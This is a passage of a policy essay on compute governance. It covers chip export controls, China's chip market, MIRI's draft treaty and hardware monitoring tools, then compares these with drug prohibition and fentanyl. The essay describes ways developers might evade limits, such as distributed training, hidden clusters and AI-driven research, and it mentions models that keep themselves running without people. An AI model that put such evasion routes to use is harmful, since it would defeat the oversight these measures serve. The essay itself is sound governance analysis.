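Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that how far efficiency gains undermine compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more. Their main reply is that the largest developers will usually meet a new danger first, so regulators who watch those developers get a warning. Whether the warning helps depends on the danger. Better models may be able to protect software, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model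 had designed. They want governments to step in early and restrict the spread of abilities that favour the attacker this strongly.

Some dangerous models may never need much compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, cite AlphaFold 2, which used fewer than 10^23 operations and predicted protein structures better than any human. A limit low enough to cover models of that size would also cover many harmless ones, and Heim et al. concede that compute may be the wrong tool in such cases.

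The leaders' advantage can also disappear when performance on a task reaches a ceiling. Image classifiers passed 99 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and more compute has been of little use for that task since. Smaller developers catch up on such tasks, and a regulator can then no longer learn who has the capability by watching the largest clusters.

A developer can also avoid training a model by downloading one that another company has released or stealing one that it keeps private. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one participant objected that China could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately, but conceded that it would probably lack the inference compute to compete with them. That shortage matters for economic or military competition, which takes many copies running at once. It matters much less if the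 danger is a virus, since a single copy of the model might be enough to create one. Compute limits do little more than delay dangers of that kind.

### China's own chip industry

Another worry is that controls create the Chinese competitors they were meant to hold back. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says in an Associated Press story, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), that his company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. IDC put its share at 34 per cent for the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in that period, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had 28 per cent of the market. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3.

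Other accounts put Chinese suppliers further ahead. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put their market share above half by July. In October, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China.

Huawei's market share rose partly because Nvidia's sales fell, so it exaggerates the growth in Huawei's output. Based on IDC's figures, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year before, and Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. If Huawei keeps up the same pace, it will ship about 1.1 million chips in 2026, close to McGuire's middle forecast of one million. Under that forecast, Huawei's output, measured in computing power, falls to 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2027. Some of Huawei's chips may also contain dies that TSMC made, so its shipments don't reliably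 show how much Chinese factories can produce.

Even so, China is getting a large number of chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that an Ascend 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100. If all the chips Huawei shipped in those six months were 910Cs, they would equal roughly 340,000 H100s, somewhat more than the largest data centre operating in late 2025. IDC's percentages also imply that China took in about two million AI chips of all makes in half a year. By number, then, China already has the "millions of chips" Amodei wrote about, and his argument now depends on how much weaker those chips are.

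Forecasts of that weakness differ. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. McGuire expects the gap to widen because SMIC has reached the limit of what its equipment can do. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he is leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. That goal covers the machinery and materials on which McGuire's argument depends, though it is a target rather than a forecast.

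China had subsidised chipmakers for years before 2022, so the controls did not start this effort, but they did give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Controls on chips therefore enlarge Huawei's market, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit what it can supply. Relaxing the chip controls may come too late to win those customers back. The Associated Press reports that by the time President Trump allowed H200 sales, Beijing had switched to encouraging Chinese chips. McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip as a bargaining tactic, but that is harder to believe now that Beijing has held back on a much better one.

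A Huawei cluster in China breaks no Chinese law, so its owner has less reason to hide it than the owner of a cluster of smuggled chips. IDC's count is vaguer about Nvidia, because it doesn't break down the company's 34 per cent share by product or show whether it includes the advanced B200 and B300 (凤凰网, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026). But the United States can't attach licence conditions to a Huawei chip or require a list of its remote users. As Chinese developers switch to such chips, monitoring their compute will increasingly depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

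## The case for restricting chips, research and cloud access together

Some researchers accept most of what critics of compute limits predict and conclude that governments should restrict research and cloud access as well as chips. They argue that limiting chips alone fails because developers can still turn to better algorithms, scattered hardware or rented machines. They also argue that having no limit wouldn't help, because AI development is becoming harder to monitor even without one.

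The main proponents work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty begins by claiming that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely result. This belief makes the proposal very strict. Many regulators would call a cap a success if it stopped nearly all large training runs, but MIRI could not, because a single hidden run might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

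MIRI's researchers also agree with the critics about how people would break a ban. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected large training runs to stay in a few large data centres without restrictions, but expected violators of a ban to work covertly, for instance by spreading the training over many sites.

### How monitoring could get harder without a limit

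*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI later. They fall into four groups: governments lose control of the hardware, training thresholds stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible. Barnett also rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors, and six difficult to reverse, including distributed training and losing track of existing chips.

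Barnett considers the remaining five almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms
- new kinds of AI that need far less compute, or that gain dangerous abilities from running longer
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of a model that can keep itself running without people

All five involve ideas or software, which people can copy. The parameters of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that all of them have been deleted. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would therefore have to monitor even small clusters.

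None of the five is about where the chips are. A policy that controls only chips thus guards against losses that governments might still repair, and does little about those they can't. (Barnett is less sure of this distinction in his text, where he writes that widespread hardware "might be effectively irreversible" too.)

Ordinary chip sales also make monitoring harder. Most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but a government that wants to rule out a secret training run has to worry about the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. If the world's stock grew from 10 million chips to 40 million while the untracked share fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the number of untracked chips would still double, from 200,000 to 400,000. Barnett adds that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on distributed training, even though no compute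 limit forces them to.

Some of Barnett's other pathways do depend on restriction. Without export controls, there would be little reason to smuggle chips. He also warns that states expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips in advance, so a limit could displace activity before it took effect. His paper lists what could go wrong without estimating how likely each pathway is. It gives good reasons to expect monitoring to get harder without a limit, but it doesn't establish whether a limit would speed this up.

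### The proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold where the EU's duties begin. A run at that limit costs about a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the limit.

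A developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but could train them further only up to 10^23 FLOP. Without that rule, developers could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that were already above the main limit in mid-2025.

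Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. By the drafters' estimate, 16 H100s could complete a 10^22 FLOP training run in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore experiment freely, but a training run of the banned size would take too long to be practical.

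Better algorithms would weaken this arrangement. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the historical rate that the drafters use. After four years, a model as capable as one trained at the 10^24 FLOP limit would take only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. Governments could keep shrinking the clusters they allow, but would eventually have to inspect home computers. The treaty therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduces the compute needed to train it, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

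This is in effect a reply to Milton Mueller, who argued that governing AI would require control of all computing. Scher and colleagues agree that limiting chips alone leads toward such control. They want to restrict research too, so that inspectors only have to check the large machines.

The treaty would restrict dispersed training in a similar way. A hundred unregistered clusters of 16 chips could finish the two-year run in a week if they worked together without losing efficiency. The treaty would ban research into training methods that make this possible, count networked machines as one cluster, and forbid owners from splitting up a cluster or rotating chips between sites to stay off the register.

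To prevent secret projects, the treaty would have inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and distributed training lets developers split one training run across many small centres. The treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

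A developer might instead move to a country outside the coalition. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to such countries. Companies there could still rent chips inside the coalition, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips, though the drafters say members could ban such rentals too.

Barnett would use renting in a similar way even before any treaty. He wants governments to restrict chip purchases by small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centres, so that the hardware stays in a few places that are easy to track. The United States currently reviews both sales of H200s to China and large rentals to Chinese companies case by case. By Barnett's reasoning, rentals are the better option if the aim is to be able to monitor the chips later.

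### How ready the monitoring tools are

Ansari rates twenty hardware tools for governing compute by how close they are to use. "Near-term" tools need engineering but no fundamental research.

| Tool | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Usable now, but takes a lot of labour |
| Power monitoring | High, steady electricity use reveals large clusters | Usable now, but can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
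| Chip registry | Each chip has an identifier that officials follow from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| Location verification | Distant servers time a chip's replies | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Needs research |
| Proof of training | The developer logs the run so that inspectors can repeat parts of it | Needs research |
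| Off-switch | The chip stops working unless an authority renews its licence | Needs research |

A registry records where a chip should be, and location verification checks whether it is there. A server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. But anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from somewhere else, and inspectors who know where a chip is still don't know what it is computing.

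Metering, proof of training and off-switches would do more to enforce a treaty, but they are much less mature. Ansari expects the most important of them to take six to eight years or more, with about half of that time needed for enough new chips to come into use. If work began now, they would be ready around the end of 2032 at the earliest. Ansari estimates that governments could lose the power to demand such features between about 2032 and 2036, as chipmaking spreads to more countries and distributed training improves. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about deployment. They think adding monitoring hardware to chips might take only one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

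Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and restrict the links between machines. Where these measures are not enough, the draft treaty requires owners to switch the chips off. A strict regime may therefore be possible with today's tools, but only if states let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Access to military data centres would be especially hard to obtain.

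### Whether anyone could enforce limits on research

Banning research is intrusive, and much of it needs very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half of them took less computing capacity than 8 H100s to develop. Scher considers clusters this small effectively undetectable, and the treaty leaves even clusters twice that size unregistered.

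He replies that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier must eventually use more chips. If they bring a new method to a registered cluster, inspectors reviewing the code could recognise that it is not on the approved list. These inspections wouldn't catch a group that both experiments and trains on hidden chips. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem.

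The number of people who can do this research is also small, probably tens of thousands at most. Scher lists 28 ways to check on them and their employers, including interviews, automated review of code, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. He expects much of the effect to come from the law itself, because most researchers and investors would obey it. He guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that now takes one year would take between 10 and 100 years. But the people who carried on would probably be the most determined, and perhaps the best funded.

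The draft treaty would let inspectors demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if its executive council agreed unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence services. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which members can't refuse a short-notice inspection requested by another member, though no member has ever requested one.

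AI systems that do research are a bigger problem, because interviews and employment records are useful only while people do the work. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A hidden project would then need chips and a capable model, but not famous scientists whose disappearance might attract attention. Inspectors could scan what people ask AI models to do, but they would have to cover almost every cluster in the world because running a model takes few chips.

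One advantage, according to Scher, is that monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. He also suggests preventing developers from building systems that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and testing how well the model does such research. That would come too late for models that already have the ability. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would probably not advance AI research very much, which made monitoring easier. They acknowledged that monitoring would get harder as models improved, so each year of delay weakens their plan.

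Critics also object that such a treaty would concentrate power. Scher accepts that governments could misuse these tools for political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Scher and colleagues also compare the treaty with the present race, whereas many critics would prefer lighter regulation to either.

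Countries outside the council also have reason to object, because the United States and China could each veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, which would control everyone else's chip purchases. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist off-switches under foreign control. Some researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

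### Thresholds as filters

A threshold that only triggers scrutiny, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, gives developers much less reason to hide than a ban does. They still have some reason, because scrutiny may lead to expensive safety measures. A developer that expects its model to do badly on the tests has the most to gain from avoiding them.

Supporters of filters deal with displacement by changing what the filters count. Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to be able to update a threshold as methods improve. The EU includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data in the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work from the main training run to those stages. President Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general one. In the *Survey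 on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

A filter is enough if most developers report honestly and the occasional missed model does limited harm. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments satisfied with this level of assurance. A filter is far too weak for anyone who thinks a single hidden model could be fatal. But the treaty may not give them enough assurance either. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

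Governments could combine the two approaches. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals with several tiers, in which duties increase with training compute and a ban applies only above the highest threshold. If that threshold were high, only a few companies would have a reason to hide training runs, and they would need clusters that are hard to conceal. MIRI notes that a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 run on 1,000, but it chose the lower threshold because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

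## Does prohibition make drugs stronger? Evidence from alcohol, cannabis and opioids

Both the critics of compute limits and MIRI's researchers expect some developers under a strict limit to change how they work instead of stopping. The critics' favourite example is American alcohol Prohibition, when drinkers did switch from beer to spirits. It is less clear how far this supports a general law that prohibition makes drugs stronger, because legal drugs have also become stronger, and because fentanyl, the synthetic opioid that replaced heroin in much of North America, is cheaper to make as well as easier to smuggle.

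### Beer, wine and spirits under Prohibition

Nobody recorded illegal sales, so the economist Clark Warburton estimated them in *The Economic Results of Prohibition* (1932) from figures on production, deaths and arrests. He estimated that beer consumption per person fell by about 70 per cent between 1911–14 and 1927–30, while wine consumption rose by about 65 per cent and spirits consumption by about 10 per cent.

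Levine and Reinarman (1991), in *From Prohibition to Regulation*, combined his estimates with a longer historical series. The table shows their figures for pure alcohol, in US gallons per person aged 15 or over, and the spirits share calculated from those figures.

| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer | Total | Spirits' share of alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 48% |
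| 1915 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1925 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 1930 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 47% |
| 1945 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 35% |

Americans had been moving towards weaker drink for decades before Prohibition. In 1870 about three-quarters of their alcohol came from spirits, and by 1915 only a third did. That share almost doubled under Prohibition and then fell again after repeal in 1933. This timing is good evidence that Prohibition caused the reversal, and it is probably the best evidence for the iron law. If beer kept its usual strength of about 5 per cent, the average drink rose from roughly 7 per cent alcohol in 1915 to 15 per cent in 1925.

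The spirits share rose mostly because beer vanished. People drank only slightly more spirits than before.

Supporters of the iron law often quote a more dramatic figure. Trevor Burrus (2018), in *How drug prohibition created the fentanyl crisis*, writes that spirits and fortified wine rose from 40 to almost 90 per cent of alcohol consumption. But Mark Thornton's chart in the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* shows spirits as a share of *spending*, a measure David Henderson objected to in Thornton's book. Spending is a poor guide to consumption because it leaves out most of the beer and wine that people made at home.

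Thornton also claims that individual drinks got stronger. He writes that most estimates put Prohibition-era products at 150 per cent or more of the strength of those made before or after, which means they were at least 50 per cent stronger. Other writers have misreported this as an increase of 150 per cent, which would make them two and a half times as strong. His note cites one book, Henry Lee's *How Dry We Were*, which mentions beer at 19 per cent alcohol and spirits at 85 per cent. Such drinks existed, but two examples are weak evidence of average strength.

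### Was it the bulk?

Relative prices moved in the direction the Alchian–Allen effect predicts. Thornton takes his figures from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition. The price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent, brandy by 433 per cent and spirits by 270 per cent, so the price of spirits relative to beer fell by more than half.

A fixed charge per gallon can't fully explain these price increases, though. Suppose spirits cost ten times as much per gallon as beer before Prohibition. A charge that raised the price of beer by 700 per cent would have raised the price of spirits by only 70 per cent, about a quarter of the actual increase. Some costs of illegality must have risen with the value of the shipment, as bribes probably did.

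Beer had other disadvantages. Brewers needed enormous tanks and many barrels, while a still could fit in an attic. Beer also spoiled quickly, and large-scale bottling and refrigeration only developed in the 1930s. A hidden brewery would therefore have been a worse business than a hidden still even if the police had never stopped a lorry.

Wine fits the iron law poorly. It is only 10 to 14 per cent alcohol, against 40 to 50 per cent for spirits, yet its consumption rose by a much larger percentage than consumption of spirits did. Levine and Reinarman explain that California growers planted thick-skinned grapes that could survive the journey to Chicago and New York in refrigerated railway wagons. Wholesalers bought the grapes and resold them in immigrant neighbourhoods, where families made wine for themselves and sold some of it. Because these families made their wine at home, they had little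 need for a more compact product.

Small producers like these supplied most of the period's alcohol, according to Levine and Reinarman, although large gangs dominated Chicago and a few other cities by the late 1920s. Alcohol became stronger where sellers had to transport it. Elsewhere, production mainly spread out among small producers. That may be the more worrying precedent for compute limits, because a regulator can count a few large producers but not thousands of small ones.

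### Did people drink less?

During Prohibition, people drank less alcohol overall while switching to stronger drinks. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated that consumption first fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to between 60 and 70 per cent. Levine and Reinarman's totals for 1925 and 1930 are close to the recovered level. Thornton, also relying on Warburton, puts the fall by the late 1920s at only about 20 per cent.

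Prohibition may not have caused even this change. Wartime tax increases had raised the duty on a gallon of spirits from $1.10 to $6.40 by February 1919, and deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis of the liver fell sharply before enforcement began. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), Miron accounted for other influences on drinking and concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on consumption and might even have increased it.

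If Miron and Zwiebel's earlier estimate reflects the effect of Prohibition, the law cut Americans' alcohol consumption by about a third while shifting it toward stronger drinks. On Miron's later estimate, that shift came with little reduction in drinking.

Levine and Reinarman cite research showing that Australia cut both spirits consumption and total drinking through a series of controls on legal sales, without a ban. Deaths from cirrhosis there fell from 9.15 per 100,000 people in 1912 to 3.83 in 1933. Australia differed from the United States in many ways, but this result fits the idea that rules people can comply with cause less displacement than prohibition does. A compute threshold that triggers reporting is more like the Australian controls than a compute cap is, since a cap is closer to Prohibition.

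### Legal cannabis and cigarettes

Cannabis became stronger after legalisation, which suggests that prohibition is not the main reason drugs get stronger. Caulkins and Humphreys (2023), in *New Drugs, Old Misery*, report that the average content of THC, the main psychoactive compound, did not exceed 5 per cent in cannabis that American police seized before 2000. Within a few years of legalisation, licensed shops were selling cannabis flower with an average labelled strength above 20 per cent. Extracts, a newer product, averaged close to 70 per cent.

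These figures don't give a clean before-and-after comparison, because the early ones come from police seizures and the later ones from product labels. Cannabis may also have become much stronger while it was still prohibited, since more than a decade passed between the early figures and 2014, when Colorado opened the country's first recreational cannabis shops. Levine and Reinarman wrote in 1991 that a crackdown on Mexican imports under President Nixon had created a domestic industry with far more potent strains. A fair test would use the same laboratory to measure cannabis over the same years in states that legalised it and states that did not.

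Even so, a theory based on smuggling does not easily explain the extracts, because shops sold this very concentrated product to customers who had little reason to hide it. Caulkins and Humphreys add that the price per unit of THC fell by 90 per cent or more in some markets, so legal competition could make strong cannabis cheap.

Keith Humphreys, a psychiatry professor at Stanford, gives other examples from legal markets in Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023). Wine has become more alcoholic since Prohibition ended. Cigarette makers enrich tobacco with nicotine and sugar because, he says, "they make more money that way". He concludes that the rising potency of drugs has "never had anything to do with prohibition".

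Cannabis and tobacco show that the profit motive can make a drug stronger without a ban, but they don't show that a ban has no effect of its own. Brewers and distillers wanted profits in 1915 as much as bootleggers did in 1925, so profit alone doesn't explain why the spirits share rose during Prohibition and fell before and after it.

### From pills to heroin to fentanyl

Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis, specialists in public-health law, revived the iron law in a 2017 article in the *International Journal of Drug Policy*. They argued that American opioid users had moved from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl because each attempt to cut off supply favoured a more compact substitute. They called the results "as predictable as they are disastrous". Other researchers had cited the article more than 200 times by 2023, according to Undark.

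The deaths occurred in roughly the order they describe. Burrus notes that in 2011 the painkiller oxycodone killed 5,587 Americans, more than any other drug, while fentanyl was tenth with 1,662 deaths. By 2016 fentanyl was first, with 18,335 deaths.

The move from pills to heroin, however, is a weak example of the iron law, because bulk had no obvious role in it. Restrictions on prescribing, and new versions of the pills that were harder to abuse, reduced the supply from licensed factories, and some users switched to heroin, which was available from dealers. The US Drug Enforcement Administration warned in 2010 that reformulated pills could cause this displacement, and heroin deaths rose by 45 per cent between 2010 and 2011.

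Heroin had also become much cheaper. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic* cites a study in which the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008. Colombian suppliers had driven the price down before the 2010 reformulation. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* gives both the shortage of pills and the cheap, pure heroin as reasons for the switch, and *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* similarly treats the restrictions on pills as probably only one cause among several.

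The move from heroin to fentanyl looks much more like the move from beer to whiskey. Fentanyl is about 30 to 40 times stronger than heroin. Daniel Ciccarone, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, estimated that all the illicit fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would fit into ten industrial barrels. The Cato Institute's *Overdose Crisis* says that smugglers' preference for strong drugs is "almost the entire reason" fentanyl took over.

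Ciccarone's colleague Sarah Mars told Undark that the iron law might be right about potency, but that potency alone didn't account for fentanyl's spread. Heroin is made from poppies grown in open fields, whereas a chemist can make fentanyl anywhere. According to UCSF's *Drug Wholesalers Drove Fentanyl's Deadly Rise, Report Concludes* (2018), blight, pests and bad weather don't affect fentanyl, and it costs considerably less to produce than heroin.

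Reason's *How Innovative Responses to Prohibition Set Off a Deadly Fentanyl Explosion* supports the iron law but mentions both advantages. It quotes RAND researchers, who found that Chinese firms would ship a kilogram of nearly pure fentanyl for $2,000 to $5,000, when a kilogram of imported heroin cost around $25,000. If one kilogram of fentanyl replaces 30 kilograms of heroin, a trafficker could spend at most $5,000 instead of $750,000. Caulkins and Humphreys are more cautious, estimating that fentanyl is up to 100 times cheaper per dose at the higher levels of the market.

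Either advantage, the lower cost or the smaller size, would probably have been enough for traffickers to switch from heroin. They would still have switched to save that much money if there had been no police, and they would still have preferred a load one-thirtieth the size if both drugs had cost the same per dose. It is therefore impossible to tell from the switch which advantage mattered more. The two also overlap, because the $25,000 includes what smugglers charged for getting the heroin past the police.

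Users' tastes explain much less. *Illicit fentanyls in the opioid street market* (Mars, Rosenblum and Ciccarone, 2019) attributes fentanyl's spread mainly to wholesalers rather than to demand from users. Many buyers didn't know they were getting fentanyl because it is a white powder that looks like many others. Burrus cites interviews in Rhode Island in which nearly all the regular heroin users who had tried fentanyl said they strongly disliked it.

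### Fentanyl's late arrival

Fentanyl's low cost and compactness don't explain why it took so long to become a major problem. Caulkins and Humphreys note that chemists first made it in 1959 and that people had recognised its economic advantage over heroin by the 1970s. Heroin was illegal throughout this period, yet illegally made fentanyl did not become a major problem until around 2015.

They credit the police with quickly ending several earlier outbreaks. If they are right, enforcement kept a stronger drug off the market for more than a generation, nearly the reverse of what the iron law predicts. Both men support keeping these drugs illegal, and an outbreak that ended after a police operation may have ended for other reasons. But anyone who thinks enforcement brought fentanyl in has to explain why forty years of enforcement hadn't already done so. Part of the answer may be that police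 could no longer end an outbreak by closing one laboratory, because simpler recipes and the chemicals they require had become available over the internet.

More recent statistics don't establish whether enforcement makes drugs stronger. *The Opioids of the Masses* (Peterson and Wood, 2023) found that enforcement and deaths from strong opioids had risen together. Annual heroin seizures grew by about 321 per cent between 2008 and 2017, and federal heroin arrests by about 145 per cent between 2007 and 2017. But a large increase in the supply of cheap drugs would raise seizures, arrests and deaths even if enforcement had no effect on what traffickers chose to sell.

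### Pills that are mostly filler

Jonathan Caulkins's best argument against the iron law is that traffickers now ship much of their fentanyl in a bulky form. It crosses the border in pills that weigh about 120 milligrams and contain, on average, about 2 milligrams of fentanyl, with filler making up the rest. If Mexican traffickers cared a great deal about bulk, he told Undark, "they'd press the pills on this side of the border", which would let them carry one-sixtieth of the weight.

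Fentanyl is 30 to 40 times as strong as heroin, so 2 milligrams of it is equivalent to 60 to 80 milligrams of pure heroin. The finished pill weighs more than that. Traffickers who ship pills therefore give up all of fentanyl's advantage in bulk over pure heroin, but they still prefer fentanyl.

A defender of the iron law could reply that pressing pills in the United States is risky too, so traffickers may accept a bulkier load to keep their factories away from American police. Even as pills, the load is small. By Caulkins and Humphreys's figures, a pound of pure fentanyl makes 200,000 pills, which would weigh 24 kilograms at 120 milligrams each. That is easy to hide in any of the seven million trucks and containers that cross the southern border every year, so smugglers may gain very little from making the load more compact. Pill smuggling also isn't evidence that bulk was unimportant when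 fentanyl first spread, because traffickers only began shipping large amounts of fentanyl as pills later.

Dealers also have a reason to make drugs weaker. Caulkins says that when enforcement makes a drug scarce, its price can rise and its purity can fall, because sellers dilute what they have. Dealers in many American cities now cut fentanyl with xylazine, a veterinary sedative. That leaves less opioid in each bag, though xylazine causes severe wounds and complicates the treatment of overdoses. Edward Sisco, a chemist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found 174 combinations of substances in 496 samples from 2021 and 2022.

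Enforcement can also make drugs more dangerous without changing their strength. A study of Marion County, Indiana, found that fatal overdoses rose nearby in the three weeks after police seized opioids. Jennifer Carroll, who co-wrote the study, told Undark that the deaths come less from potency than from people being unable to judge a dose. A user whose regular dealer is in jail has to buy from a stranger and knows less about what the drugs contain.

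### A copper law

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Humphreys says that an iron law "has to hold everywhere", and by that standard he has refuted this one. But Beletsky now calls it a useful rule of thumb that is "not an ironclad law", and Davis says they never meant that prohibition was the only thing that makes drugs stronger. Peter Reuter, a drug policy economist at the University of Maryland, thinks the idea reflects something real but dislikes the name, and suggests "copper law" instead.

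The cause of heroin's replacement is still disputed. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents*, a 2025 study from British Columbia, calls it a prime example of the iron law. *‘Narconomics,’ not prohibition, is behind the rise in synthetic drugs*, an opinion piece from the same year, attributes it to ordinary economics. *Fentanyl Purity and Overdose Decline* (2026) describes the original causes of changes in the drug supply as poorly understood.

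Reuter's version seems about right. Sellers of a banned product tend to move to stronger forms when their risk of arrest depends mainly on bulk, the stronger form is no harder to make in secret, and buyers accept it or have no choice. Whiskey met these conditions in 1925. The tendency is weaker for goods that people can make where they use them, and for goods already so compact that shrinking them further is hardly worth the effort.

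More efficient AI training, like fentanyl, is cheaper as well as easier to hide. Developers might have adopted it for the savings alone, so its spread since the export controls began is not enough to show that the controls caused it.

To tell whether smugglers favor stronger drugs because they are less bulky or because they are cheaper to produce, researchers need cases in which either the pressure to reduce bulk or the cost of production changes, but not both. Suppose customs officers installed better scanners at some border crossings but not others. If bulk matters, loads passing through the scanned crossings should become purer, while a fall in production costs would affect all crossings alike. If instead the chemicals for fentanyl became expensive while policing stayed the same, a return to heroin would suggest that cost had been the main attraction. Researchers would have to test wholesale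 shipments, because the purity of street samples also depends on how much each dealer diluted the drug. Davies's study of cocaine purity under weight-based minimum sentences comes closest to such a test, because a sentencing law changes the risk of carrying a heavy load without making cocaine cheaper to produce.

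## Substitution and shortage when a drug supply is cut at its source

Export controls on chips cut off an input to AI that a few legitimate companies make, but they don't ban AI development itself. Alcohol Prohibition is only a loose precedent because it banned the finished product. Closer precedents are cases in which a manufacturer withdrew a legal medicine that people misused, or a government restricted precursors, the chemicals used to make a drug. Some of these measures caused a shortage, but after others, users or makers found a replacement almost at once.

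### OxyContin users and heroin

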